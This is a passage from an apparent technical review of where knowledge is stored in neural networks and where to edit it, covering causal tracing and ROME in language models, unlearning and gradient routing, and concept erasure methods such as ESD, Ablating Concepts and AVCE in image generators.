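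Meng and colleagues inferred from this that middle-layer MLPs retrieve facts about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. They based ROME, which edits one middle MLP, on this theory and took its success as support for the theory.

### Testing the inference one fact at a time

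Averages over many facts can't show whether causal tracing identifies the right layer for a particular fact. When Hase and colleagues used it on GPT-J, many facts appeared to be stored outside layers 4 to 9, a range where ROME and MEMIT can edit successfully. Some appeared to be in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20.

Hase and colleagues also measured the tracing effect of GPT-J's MLPs at each layer for the 652 facts in their ROME experiment. They replaced each fact with a false one, in separate edits at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. If tracing showed where to edit, edits at a given layer should have worked best on the facts with the largest tracing effects there. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers.

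The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effects raised this only to 94.8%. One weakness of this comparison is that ROME's average score at layer 6 was 99%, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. Other editing methods left more variation to explain, but tracing still added little. With capped fine-tuning of a single layer, the choice of layer explained 75.6% of the variation and tracing added 0.2 percentage points.

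Another possibility is that models spread most facts over so many layers that any edit changes part of the stored fact. To test this, Hase and colleagues looked separately at 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Tracing still added only 0.2 points. They reached the same conclusion with GPT-2 XL, with a second set of facts, and with a method that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them.

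They also changed the editing task to make it more like causal tracing. Normally the task is to replace a true answer with a false one, for instance by placing the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. For this task and each of four variants, the table shows the largest improvement from tracing among the four editing methods.

| Task | Aim of the edit | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|
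| Error injection | Make "Sweden" the answer | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Make the answer the one the model gives when the subject is noisy | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" the answer even when the subject is noisy | 3.2 points |

Fact forcing uses the same noisy input as causal tracing and also aims to recover the true answer, yet tracing helped mainly when the edit used fine-tuning, adding 2.7 points for one layer and 3.2 for five. With ROME and MEMIT, it added less than a point. The result for erasure is more surprising, since knowing where a fact is stored ought to be most useful for removing it.

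Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override information stored elsewhere. Each layer adds to the running representation, so a strong enough addition at one layer could outweigh what several others have contributed. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They acknowledge as a difficulty that later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones.

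Causal tracing may still accurately measure where activations carry information during one run, but editing depends on which weights can change the answer. Hase and colleagues also point out that tracing correctly identified the last token of the subject's name as important. ROME works better there, on average, than at other tokens.

For ROME, the choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variation in paraphrase scores and 1.1% of the variation in neighborhood scores. Adding the tracing effect raised these figures to 30.3% and 1.5%. Most of the variation in how far an edit spread therefore came from something else, perhaps the facts themselves.

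Hase and colleagues also measured whether an edit disturbed the model's general description of the subject. They had the original model continue prompts such as "Paris is a", then checked how much less likely those continuations became after an edit. Editing later layers generally disturbed the continuations less, although editing earlier layers gave better results on most of the other tests. So the best layer for changing an answer may be a poor choice for preserving what else the model says about the subject.

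### Removing a fact or blocking the route to it

An edit can change the answer to one prompt without removing the original fact from the model. The fact may then reappear when someone asks in a different way. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that location matters for this reason, even if many locations work equally well on the original prompt. (Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses specified knowledge.)

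Guo and colleagues divide factual recall into two stages. In the lookup stage, MLPs add information about the subject, such as which sport an athlete plays, to the running representation. In the extraction stage, attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) and later MLPs turn that information into an answer. Guo and colleagues expected methods such as causal tracing, which rate components by their effect on the output, to favor the extraction mechanisms that many facts share over the lookup of individual facts.

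To find the lookup stage for athletes, they trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer, then selected the MLPs in the layers where accuracy rose rapidly. CounterFact's answers don't fall into a few categories, so for those facts they first identified the components with the largest direct effect on the answer, and then the MLPs that contributed most through those components.

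The selected components in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B were fine-tuned so that the models would name the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. The training also included other facts and general text, to limit side effects. The lookup, tracing and random selections all contained the same number of parameters.

The biggest differences appeared when Guo and colleagues changed the format of the question. They trained on prompts that state a fact for the model to complete, then tested with multiple-choice questions. Only the lookup edits carried over meaningfully, exceeding the other selections by more than 40% in how often the model chose the new answer. On CounterFact, the lookup edits also did best on multiple-choice questions and paraphrases without losing specificity, as they produced slightly fewer errors on neighboring facts.

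In a second test, Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and measured accuracy on the other half. Models edited at the locations identified by causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the apparently forgotten information, while models with lookup edits recovered about 20%. Classifiers could also still identify the original sport from the early layers of the tracing-edited models with almost 100% accuracy. This last result is weaker support for the lookup edits, because the researchers had used the same kind of classifier to choose where to make those edits.

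Location mattered much less when the edit relabeled every athlete in one sport as a golfer. Most selections of parameters did about equally well, though lookup did slightly better on multiple-choice questions. This may be because the training examples covered a whole category and so encouraged a broad change wherever the edit was made.

Guo and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing, because Guo's group found that editing the locations it identified often worked no better than training the whole model. The two groups disagree about whether any other way of choosing a location can help.

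### Planting knowledge in known weights

When editing at a supposed storage site fails, either the site was misidentified or the location of the edit doesn't matter. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* by deciding in advance where a model would store new facts.

Lee and colleagues first tested three existing methods for finding the relevant weights. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B on 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, then tried to make the models unlearn a tenth of them. Each method selected 10% of the columns in the MLP down-projections for unlearning. The researchers scored the balance between forgetting and retention throughout unlearning. Randomly chosen columns scored 0.529 in Llama and 0.582 in OLMo, while the best results from the three methods were 0.525 and 0.542.

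In the controlled experiment, the researchers first trained all of a model's parameters on the facts to be kept. They then trained only a random 10% of the down-projection columns on the facts to be removed, which confined everything the model learned about those facts to known columns. Finally, they ran unlearning either in those columns or in a different random 10%.

Editing the true location gave no reliable advantage over editing a random one. Across two models, four unlearning methods and two measures, none of the 16 differences was statistically significant. With one method, Llama scored 0.619 when edited in the true location and 0.625 when edited in the random one. Lee and colleagues also trained each set of columns to reproduce the MLP outputs of the model that had never seen the removed facts. The random columns matched those outputs about as closely as the true ones did. This fits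 the idea that an edit can override information stored elsewhere.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, took a more favorable view of using where knowledge is stored to decide where to edit. They trained language models with one billion and seven billion parameters on the personal details of invented people. They divided these people into six groups, three to be forgotten and three to be retained, and let each group's data change a different random 5% of the eligible weights.

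Existing unlearning methods mostly missed the weights that held the details. Boglioni and colleagues measured how well the size and direction of each weight change distinguished those weights from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SimNPO, the strongest existing method at suppressing email addresses in the smaller model, scored 0.515. The team then built OracleGrad, a simple unlearning method that changes only the weights that held the details. It produced about as much forgetting as SimNPO, with less damage to the model's general abilities.

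To test whether deleted personal details could resurface, researchers trained the edited models on questions about other people, then prompted them up to 200 times for each person whose details had been deleted. Models edited with OracleGrad leaked the fewest email addresses, while those edited with AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which restrict their edits to supposedly relevant components, leaked many. For phone numbers and driver's licenses, however, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did.

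These two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Lee and colleagues compared the true location with a random one but did not test whether the removed facts would return after further training. Boglioni and colleagues ran that test, but they compared OracleGrad with three complete unlearning methods rather than with the same procedure applied to random weights, so some of OracleGrad's advantage could come from its procedure. They had also put the retained details in separate weights, so an edit to the right place was unlikely to damage them. Combining Lee and colleagues' random control with a test of resurfacing would settle the question.

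There is also positive evidence from models trained normally, without deliberately planted knowledge. *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (Torkzadehmahani et al., 2025) identified the parameters most critical for a given set of examples and fine-tuned only those parameters on the data to be kept. This balanced unlearning and accuracy better than earlier methods did. Location methods can evidently differ a great deal, so the failure of causal tracing doesn't rule out all of them.

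### Causal tracing in image generators

Basu and colleagues applied causal tracing to text-to-image models in 2023. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) reports that Basu's team found a causal role for various visual attributes in only one part of the text encoder, its first self-attention block. This is a much narrower location than the broad band of layers found in language models.

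Basu and colleagues used it to design Diff-QuickFix, which calculates a change to a single matrix, the output projection of that first block. The edit moves the target concept toward a broader one, such as from "Van Gogh" to "painting". The method is about 1,000 times faster than full fine-tuning and does not change the denoising network.

Lee, Kim and Hwang found that editing at this location had serious side effects when the target was nudity. They measured how often a standard set of prompts produced unsafe images and how well images generated from ordinary captions matched the text. They also tried a stronger edit, which pushed the first block's activations for the target toward random directions.

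| Model | Unsafe images | Match to ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.81% | 0.310 |
| Diff-QuickFix | 7.09% | 0.273 |
| Random directions in the first block | 0.75% | 0.187 |

Their explanation is that the first block handles basic features that many concepts share. Only later blocks combine these features into abstract concepts like nudity, which depends on posture and other context. A site can therefore have a strong causal effect on a concept and still be a poor place to edit that concept without changing others.

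Lee, Kim and Hwang's method, HiRM, also updates only the weights of the first block, but its training objective applies to the output of the last one. The first block can then change in whatever way moves the final representation of the target, instead of having its own output forced in a chosen direction. Lee, Kim and Hwang report a better balance between erasing targets and preserving other images than earlier methods. Because HiRM and the random-direction edit both change only the first block, HiRM's improvement over that edit reflects the objective more than the location.

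### Choosing the location during training

Developers can avoid searching for knowledge by controlling where a model stores it. In ordinary training, every example can update every parameter. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed masking the training signal so that each kind of example can update only the parts of the network that the developer chooses. Deleting one of those parts after training should then remove what the model learned there.

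They tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They wanted to remove its ability to predict stories that mention forests or trees, which made up a fifth of the data. They added extra MLP neurons, routed selected words from those stories to them, and deleted the neurons after training. A short round of training on the other stories repaired some of the damage from the deletion.

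Cloud and colleagues compared gradient routing with a model trained without the forest stories and with RMU, an unlearning method that fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its internal activations on unwanted text. When every forest story had a label, RMU produced the strongest forgetting at first, but retraining on 64 of the stories undid most of it. After this retraining, gradient routing did about as well as RMU, once the researchers had corrected for the general harm that routing did to the model. The model trained without the stories was the hardest to retrain.

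Gradient routing did better than the alternatives when some of the forest stories had no label. Filtering leaves unlabeled stories in the training data, so the model learns from them. Routing can still direct much of that learning to the reserved neurons, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the neurons are useful for predicting labeled stories, they also help with unlabeled ones, which reduces the training signal for the rest of the network to learn the same thing. However, gradient routing also worsened performance on ordinary stories.

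Absorption also means that deletion can remove more than what was labeled. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting the neurons raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 1.69 on virology papers. The deletion was not selective at first, since it also raised the loss on general web text by 1.94.

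They then fine-tuned the model briefly on general text and retrained it on two virology examples. The remaining increase was 0.18 for virology and 0.03 for general text. Excluding the 20 routed tokens from the calculation hardly changed the virology figure, so the model had lost more than its ability to predict those words. However, the final result depended on this further training as well as on the location of the edit.

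Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, a project of Anthropic's fellows program, developed a version called selective gradient masking. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and reserved one of its 32 attention heads and 64 of its 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. The training treated three kinds of article differently:

| Article | Reserved parameters during prediction | Parameters updated |
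|---|---|---|
| Labeled as biology | Active | Reserved ones only |
| A random 10% of the rest | Set to zero | All except the reserved ones |
| The remaining 90% | Active | All |

The second group teaches the model to work without the reserved parameters, which the developers set to zero at the end. This method removed more biology knowledge than leaving biology articles out of the training data. It also removed more than leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science articles together, and it preserved more knowledge of the last three fields than that broader filtering did. The penalty was equivalent to about 5% of the training compute.

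The removal was also harder to reverse than with ordinary unlearning. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a mixture of biology and other text until the models predicted biology as well as a normally trained one. This took 350 steps after either selective gradient masking or the stricter filtering, and 50 steps after RMU, an ordinary unlearning method. Some of the difference may come from the masked model being slightly worse overall. When they compared it with filtered models that were equally weak on general text, its recovery eventually matched that of the model trained without biology articles.

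Shilov and colleagues treat these results as a proof of concept. Their largest model was very small, and they measured prediction loss instead of performance on dangerous tasks. They also expect that a user could supply the missing information in the prompt. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) has since applied routing to much larger models, of eight billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning. The method routes updates into adapters on a frozen model, so a developer does not have to train the whole model from scratch.

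Selective gradient masking also lets researchers test why removing some knowledge damages other knowledge. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) used it for different fractions of training to produce six models with the same design and data. The more masking a model received, the more its final-layer activations for biology differed from those for other subjects. The researchers then left the reserved parameters in place and applied three standard unlearning methods, none of which used information about where the biology knowledge was stored.

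At the same level of forgetting, two of the methods did about a quarter as much damage to other knowledge in the models with the most separate activations. With the third method, the reduction was only about 1.3-fold, and the results for different models overlapped. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking may also have changed other properties of the models. Still, the data and unlearning methods were the same, so differences between the trained models must have caused the differences in damage. An edit at a given site can therefore be narrow in one model and broad in another, depending on how much the targeted knowledge overlaps with the model's other knowledge.

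## The same erasure applied to different parts of image models

Researchers can choose an edit site by finding where a model stores something, or by making the same edit at several sites and comparing the results. Stable Diffusion suits this comparison because the layers that receive information from the prompt are clearly separated from those that receive only image features. Gandikota and colleagues used this separation to test Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a method of concept erasure, which means changing a generator's weights so that it no longer produces a chosen style, object or kind of content. ESD has two variants with the same training objective but different edit sites.

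### How ESD erases a concept

ESD needs only the name of a concept and no example pictures. It aims to make a picture less likely the more strongly the original model links it with that name. Let *P*\*(*x*) be the probability that the original model generates picture *x*, and let *P*\*(*c* | *x*) be the probability, according to the same model, that *x* shows the concept *c*. The edited model should then generate *x* with probability

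$$P(x) \propto \frac{P^*(x)}{P^*(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The number η sets the strength of the erasure. At η = 1, a picture with a concept probability of 0.8 becomes eight times less likely relative to one with a concept probability of 0.1.

The denoising network never outputs these probabilities, but its noise predictions carry equivalent information. Its prediction for an unfinished picture *x*ₜ is proportional to the gradient of the picture's log-probability, with the sign reversed. Taking the gradient of the logarithm on both sides of the formula, and using Bayes' rule to rewrite *P*\*(*c* | *x*), gives a target for the edited model's noise prediction:

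$$\epsilon_{target} = \epsilon^*(x_t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon^*(x_t, c) - \epsilon^*(x_t)\big]$$

Here ε\*(*x*ₜ, *c*) is the original model's prediction with the concept's name as the prompt, and ε\*(*x*ₜ) is its prediction with an empty prompt. The bracket is what the name adds to the prediction, and ESD subtracts it. If one entry of the prediction is 0.2 with an empty prompt and 0.5 with "Van Gogh", the target is −0.1 at strength 1 and −0.7 at strength 3.

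Each training step works as follows:

1. The edited model starts generating a picture from the concept's name and stops partway.
2. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise in that picture twice, once with the name and once with an empty prompt.
3. The formula combines these predictions into a target.
4. Training adjusts the chosen parameters so that the edited model's prediction for the name moves toward the target.

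Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 of these steps for every model at the same learning rate. The objective covers only the concept's own prompt and does not constrain the model's outputs for other prompts, so the effect on those outputs depends on which parameters change and how.

### Cross-attention or everything else

ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u trains the rest of the denoising network, including self-attention and the convolutions. Gandikota and colleagues chose this split because only cross-attention depends directly on the prompt's text.

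"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" recommends ESD-x for erasures that should depend on the prompt, such as a named artist's style, and ESD-u for erasures that should hold whatever the prompt says, such as nudity. It also uses ESD-u to remove whole classes of objects.

During training, the layers that ESD-u edits receive features of half-finished pictures in Van Gogh's style, so they can reach the target by changing how they respond to those features wherever they appear.

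### Nudity from prompts that don't ask for it

Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P) is a set of 4,703 prompts that often contain no explicit words but tend to produce offensive pictures. Gandikota and colleagues erased the single word "nudity" and then generated pictures from these prompts. They counted a picture as inappropriate if either of two automatic classifiers flagged it. The table gives the share of inappropriate pictures, with both variants at strength 3.

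| Type of prompt | Original model | ESD-x | ESD-u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Hate | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Harassment | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Self-harm | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Shocking | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Illegal activity | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Violence | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

On sexual prompts, ESD-u lowered the share by 23 points and ESD-x by 12. Even at strength 1, its weakest setting, ESD-u lowered the share to 0.16 and so erased more than ESD-x did at strength 3.

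In the other rows, ESD-u's effects seem to have spread further beyond the target than ESD-x's, even after allowing for its greater success on the target itself. If ESD-u were simply twice as effective as ESD-x, its effect on the other categories should also be about twice as large. This was true for hate, where the shares fell by 21 points with ESD-u and 10 with ESD-x. But ESD-u's effect was more than three times as large for harassment, self-harm and shocking content, and more than four times as large for violence and illegal activity. The comparison is rough, because pictures in the other categories can also contain nudity, and some of the differences are only a few points.

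Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*, repeated the comparison with the same version of Stable Diffusion and the same prompts. They measured the share of pictures in which a detector found exposed body parts, using four confidence thresholds. At the lowest threshold, the share was 16.69% for the original model, 10.25% for ESD-x and 5.32% for ESD-u. At the highest, it was 2.02%, 0.68% and 0.23%. ESD-u also had a lower share than ESD-x at the two thresholds in between.

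These experiments are good evidence that ESD-u is better at removing nudity when the prompt doesn't mention it. They provide less evidence about side effects, because neither team compared the variants' effects on harmless pictures at the same level of nudity removal.

ESD-u can also change many times more weights than ESD-x, and part of its advantage may come from that. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, calculate that the key and value matrices of cross-attention hold 2.23% of the denoising network's parameters in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 13.27% in SDXL, a larger successor.

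Strength affects breadth even when the site stays the same. Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity with ESD-u at three strengths and measured how well a classifier could recognize ordinary objects in the edited model's pictures:

| Strength | Nudity removed | Fall in object recognition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Raising the strength from 1 to 10 removed only a little more nudity but made the side effect almost five times as large.

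### Objects

Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to make ten models, each with one object class erased, such as golf balls or French horns. They generated 500 pictures of every class with each model and checked whether a standard image classifier recognized them. Average accuracy fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on the erased class and to 63.2% on the other nine.

The side effects varied widely between classes. Erasing the French horn cut the classifier's accuracy on that class from 99.6% to 0.4% and on the other classes from 75.8% to 49.4%. Erasing churches caused the least damage, lowering accuracy on the other classes from 78.7% to 71.6%, but it was also the least successful erasure. The classifier still recognized 54.2% of the churches, because the edit tended to remove distinctive details such as crosses and leave the building.

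This test didn't include ESD-x, so the damage to other classes can't be attributed to where the edit was made. Results from other methods suggest that cross-attention edits can be just as damaging. Bui and colleagues erased five of the same ten classes at once. Before editing, the classifier recognized the other five classes 78.0% of the time. Unified Concept Editing, which changes only cross-attention, removed the five targets completely but lowered recognition of the others to 23.4%. Bui's own method, which also edits cross-attention when the target is an object, removed the targets 98.6% of the time and left recognition of the others at 55.2%.

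*Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2024) gives an example of spillover from ESD-x itself. After the Eiffel Tower was erased, its CLIP score, an automatic measure of how well pictures match a prompt, fell from 0.256 to 0.111. The score also fell from 0.283 to 0.177 for Tokyo Tower, which has a similar shape and name, but only from 0.286 to 0.274 for a triumphal arch. These figures need some caution because, in the same comparison, an ESD-x model meant to erase Monet's style has scores identical to the original model's for all three artists tested, which suggests an error somewhere.

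### Artistic styles

Gandikota and colleagues tested style erasure with 13 participants. Each participant saw five real works by an artist and a sixth picture, and rated from 1 to 5 their confidence that the same artist had made the sixth. Pictures that the original model generated in the style of one of five artists averaged 3.21, slightly more than the 3.16 for real works by similar artists. After ESD-x erased the artist's style, the average fell to 1.12.

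When ESD-x had erased a different artist, the average was 2.92. The margins of error for 3.21 and 2.92 overlap slightly, so participants noticed little if any damage to other styles.

Results from an automatic measure of visual difference are less clear-cut. The researchers erased ten artists in turn and compared pictures from before and after each edit. Pictures in the erased style changed by an average of 0.38 on this measure. Pictures in other styles, which ESD-x should have left alone, changed by 0.21, more than half as much. Some of that change may be harmless, because the measure also responds to details such as the position of a tree.

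The user study did not include ESD-u, so the claim that ESD-u removes a style more broadly than ESD-x rests on example pictures from the Van Gogh edits. The examples match what we would expect from the model's structure, but they don't show how large or how common the difference is.

Erasing a phrase with ESD-x can also affect prompts that describe the same thing in different words. Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-x to erase five descriptions of the Eiffel Tower, including "Parisian Iron Lady" and "A famous landmark of Paris", each from a separate model. They generated 100 pictures per model from prompts that named the tower. It appeared in 79 of the original model's pictures and in an average of 38 for the edited models. They report similar results when they erased the name and used the descriptions as prompts.

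Phrases with similar meanings can have similar text vectors, so an edit to cross-attention is specific to a range of meanings, which can include both synonyms of the target and unrelated things that resemble it.

### Cross-attention, embeddings or the whole network

Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, compared three sites using a different objective. ESD pushes the model away from a concept, while their method pulls it toward a replacement that the developer chooses. To erase Grumpy Cat, a cat that became famous online, the replacement is an ordinary cat. Training minimizes the difference between the model's noise predictions for two prompts:

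$$\lVert\, \epsilon(x_t, \text{"photo of a cat"}) - \epsilon(x_t, \text{"photo of a Grumpy Cat"}) \,\rVert$$

The method treats the prediction for the ordinary cat as fixed, so only the prediction for Grumpy Cat has to change. The experiments applied this erasure separately to the key and value matrices of cross-attention, the text embeddings, and every parameter of the denoising network.

Erasure worked for four characters, including Snoopy and R2D2, and for four artists' styles, whether training changed the embeddings, cross-attention, or the whole network. Training the embeddings or cross-attention took effect sooner than training the whole network. Training cross-attention damaged closely related concepts, such as other breeds of cat, slightly more than training the embeddings did.

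The embedding edit was easier to get around, though. A small misspelling of the name could bring the erased character back, while the cross-attention edit usually still worked. This is probably because a misspelled name breaks into different tokens, whose embeddings the edit never changed. The text encoder can still produce a vector close to that of the correct name, so the cross-attention edit would still apply to it.

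Training the whole network can change all the weights that ESD-u changes, yet Kumari and colleagues report that it removed styles with little effect on related ones. One possible reason is that cross-attention could also change, which gave the network a direct way to tell prompts apart. ESD-u, by contrast, has to produce the whole effect in layers that receive only image features.

The broad effect of ESD-u on style may depend on the training settings and objective as well as on the site. Kumari's team chose the best learning rate for each site, and their rate for the whole network was one-twentieth of the rate Gandikota's team used for ESD-u. They also trained for 200 steps instead of 1,000, and their objective, unlike the one for ESD-u, gave the model something specific to draw in place of the target.

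Training the whole network worked best for removing memorized images, which are near-copies of pictures from the training data. Kumari and colleagues chose eight captions that each made Stable Diffusion reproduce a particular image. Training the whole network reduced the average share of close copies among the pictures generated from these captions from 60.1% to 0.3%. They give no figures for training other parts of the model, and they used a higher learning rate and 800 steps for most of these images.

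Memorized images may need a broader edit because many prompts can produce them. When the researchers paraphrased a caption, the model often generated the same image, so they trained on the original caption and the three paraphrases that most often produced it. The case for using ESD-u on nudity is similar, since those unwanted images also don't depend on one particular wording.

Their method still missed some indirect prompts. After they erased Van Gogh's style, the model could still produce his best-known painting from the prompt "starry night painting", which doesn't name him. They could remove the painting by erasing its title as well. The Van Gogh edit also made some pictures in Monet's style worse.

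### Inside the text encoder

Developers can also leave the denoising network alone and change how the text encoder represents the concept. Fuchi and Takagi do this with four real pictures of the target. Normal training makes the model better at predicting the noise added to a captioned picture, but they train the text encoder to make those predictions worse. They stop after a few passes through the pictures, so the method takes seven or eight seconds.

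Their standard version trains all the MLPs in the text encoder and its last self-attention layer. To test this choice, they tried to erase Snoopy by training different parts:

| Parts of the text encoder trained | Result |
|---|---|
| Output matrix of the first self-attention layer | Snoopy remained |
| All four matrices of the first self-attention layer | Snoopy remained |
| All MLPs | Snoopy disappeared by the end of the fifth pass |
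| All MLPs and the last self-attention layer | Snoopy disappeared earlier |
| The whole text encoder | Snoopy disappeared earlier |

Fuchi and Takagi conclude that the text encoder stores its knowledge mainly in the MLPs, but their experiment is too small to show this. They judged the results by eye for one character, and training consisted of only ten updates over five passes through four pictures.

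The sites also differed in size. The encoder has twelve layers, and each MLP has twice as many weights as a self-attention layer, so the MLPs together have 24 times as many weights as the first self-attention layer. The smaller site may not have had time to change enough in so few updates.

Diff-QuickFix supports this reading because it erases concepts by changing only the first layer's output matrix, and it calculates the change directly instead of taking a few small training steps. Editing the same matrix can therefore appear useless or sufficient, depending on the editing method.

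When Fuchi and Takagi erased the Eiffel Tower, their standard edit of the text encoder had fairly narrow effects. The CLIP score for Tokyo Tower fell from 0.283 to 0.262, a much smaller drop than with ESD-x. But the score for the Eiffel Tower fell only to 0.212, compared with 0.111 for ESD-x, so the two methods weren't compared at equal levels of success. Success is also hard to judge from these scores, because the text encoder edit tended to replace the Eiffel Tower with another tower, while ESD-x replaced it with something unrelated, which lowers the score further even if both models have lost the concept.

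Editing the text encoder has the advantage that a developer can reuse the edited encoder in other image generators that rely on the same one, as Kim and Qi (2025) describe in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. But because the encoder can be swapped out, anyone with access to the model's files can undo the edit by putting the original back, as Bui and colleagues point out.

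### Limiting the spread through the objective

A developer can also make an edit narrower while editing the same parameters, by penalizing unwanted changes. *All but One* (Hong, Lee and Woo, 2023) found that ESD altered the layout and content of pictures unrelated to the target. The paper attributes much of the damage to changes in the model's predictions for an empty prompt, which contribute to every picture.

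Their objective treats the two kinds of change separately. Let *c* be the concept to erase and *c′* its replacement, and let ε be the edited model's prediction and ε\* the original's. Leaving out some scale factors, training minimizes

$$\big\lVert [\epsilon(x_t,c)-\epsilon(x_t)] - [\epsilon^*(x_t,c')-\epsilon^*(x_t)] \big\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \epsilon(x_t)-\epsilon^*(x_t)\rVert^2$$

The first part changes what the concept's name adds to the prediction. The second keeps the prediction for an empty prompt close to the original, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Hong and colleagues also block the first part from adjusting the edited model's prediction for the empty prompt, because training could otherwise reduce the error by changing that prediction instead.

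Protecting only the empty prompt can fail to protect related concepts. Bui and colleagues found that erasing "nudity" did the most damage to pictures of people, while erasing "garbage truck" mainly affected boats, cars and buses. Neutral prompts such as "a photo" changed much less, so they are a poor guide to which concepts need protection. Before each update, their method therefore searches a list of common words for the concept the edit has disturbed most, then adds a penalty for changing it.

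They tested this method on erasing nudity, editing the same site as ESD-u. The share of pictures with exposed body parts was 3.64%, compared with 5.32% for ESD-u. A standard measure of picture quality, on which lower is better, also improved from 17.14 to 15.52. A better objective erased nudity more completely and did less damage at the same site, so ESD-u's side effects are not simply the result of editing outside cross-attention.

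### Editing both kinds of attention

Some recent methods edit cross-attention and self-attention together. Deng and colleagues argue that an edit to cross-attention can stop prompts from producing a concept while leaving the network able to draw it. They check for this with an earlier test. They have the original model generate a picture of the concept, add noise until the picture is 60% of the way to pure noise, and then have the edited model remove the noise with an empty prompt. If the concept reappears, they count it as still present in the network.

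The AVCE method first searches for text vectors that still produce the target but lie far from the vector for its name. It then edits the key and value matrices of cross-attention so that the target gives the same response as an empty prompt. This calculation resembles the one in Unified Concept Editing.

The self-attention edit works on the picture instead. AVCE finds the positions where the target's name most affects the image and averages the features there into a vector *v*. For a single target, it changes each key and value matrix to

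$$W' = W\,(I + \kappa\, v v^{T})^{-1}$$

where *I* is the identity matrix and κ sets the strength. This divides the matrix's response to *v* by 1 + κ‖*v*‖² and leaves its response to features at right angles to *v* unchanged. If *v* has length 1 and κ is 1, the response is halved. The edit affects any picture with features along *v*, whatever the prompt, so it is broad in the same way as ESD-u.

A final stage trains the two sites in turn. While training self-attention, AVCE temporarily restores the original cross-attention weights, so self-attention has to suppress the concept without help from the cross-attention edit. Both steps also penalize changes to pictures from neutral prompts.

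Deng and colleagues compared AVCE with ESD on SDXL. For the object test, they erased several classes from one model at the same time.

| Measure | Original SDXL | ESD | AVCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased objects that a classifier still recognized | 87.23% | 77.83% | 8.15% |
| Classifier's confidence that an erased object returned in the test without a prompt | Not given | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| Exposed body parts detected after erasing nudity | 694 | 317 | 77 |

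AVCE produced slightly worse images than ESD on ordinary captions, scoring 14.87 compared with 13.87, where lower is better. The original model scored 11.92.

These results show that a method that edits both sites can work much better than earlier ones, but not that editing the second site causes the improvement. AVCE also has a different objective and searches for alternative text vectors, and the researchers did not test it with either kind of attention left unchanged. The test without a prompt also has a weakness, because a noisy picture of a golf ball still contains some information about the golf ball. A model that never learned the concept might also partly restore the picture, and the researchers give no score for such a model.

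*Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) instead edits a single block of the denoising network. To choose it, the method uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. It compares the blocks that take the prompt as input and selects the one whose features are most closely tied to the target concept. For nudity, one of these features was strongly active in a block that earlier research had linked to the overall composition of a picture.

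They then record the block's outputs for prompts that contain the target, reduce the features tied to it, and train the block to produce the corrected outputs. The autoencoder isn't needed after training. On SDXL-Turbo, a version of SDXL that can generate a picture in one step, the method's rate of successful erasure was on average 36 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier method. Xiahou and colleagues also report that it preserved unrelated concepts well.

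This is evidence that thorough erasure doesn't always require editing more of the network. But the paper's "cross-attention block" is a complete transformer block, so the edit may include more than the cross-attention matrices. A model that generates an image in one step also gives the unedited layers fewer chances to rebuild the concept. No one has compared this method with AVCE on the same model and targets, and each method changes the objective as well as the parameters it edits.

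### When text and images share attention

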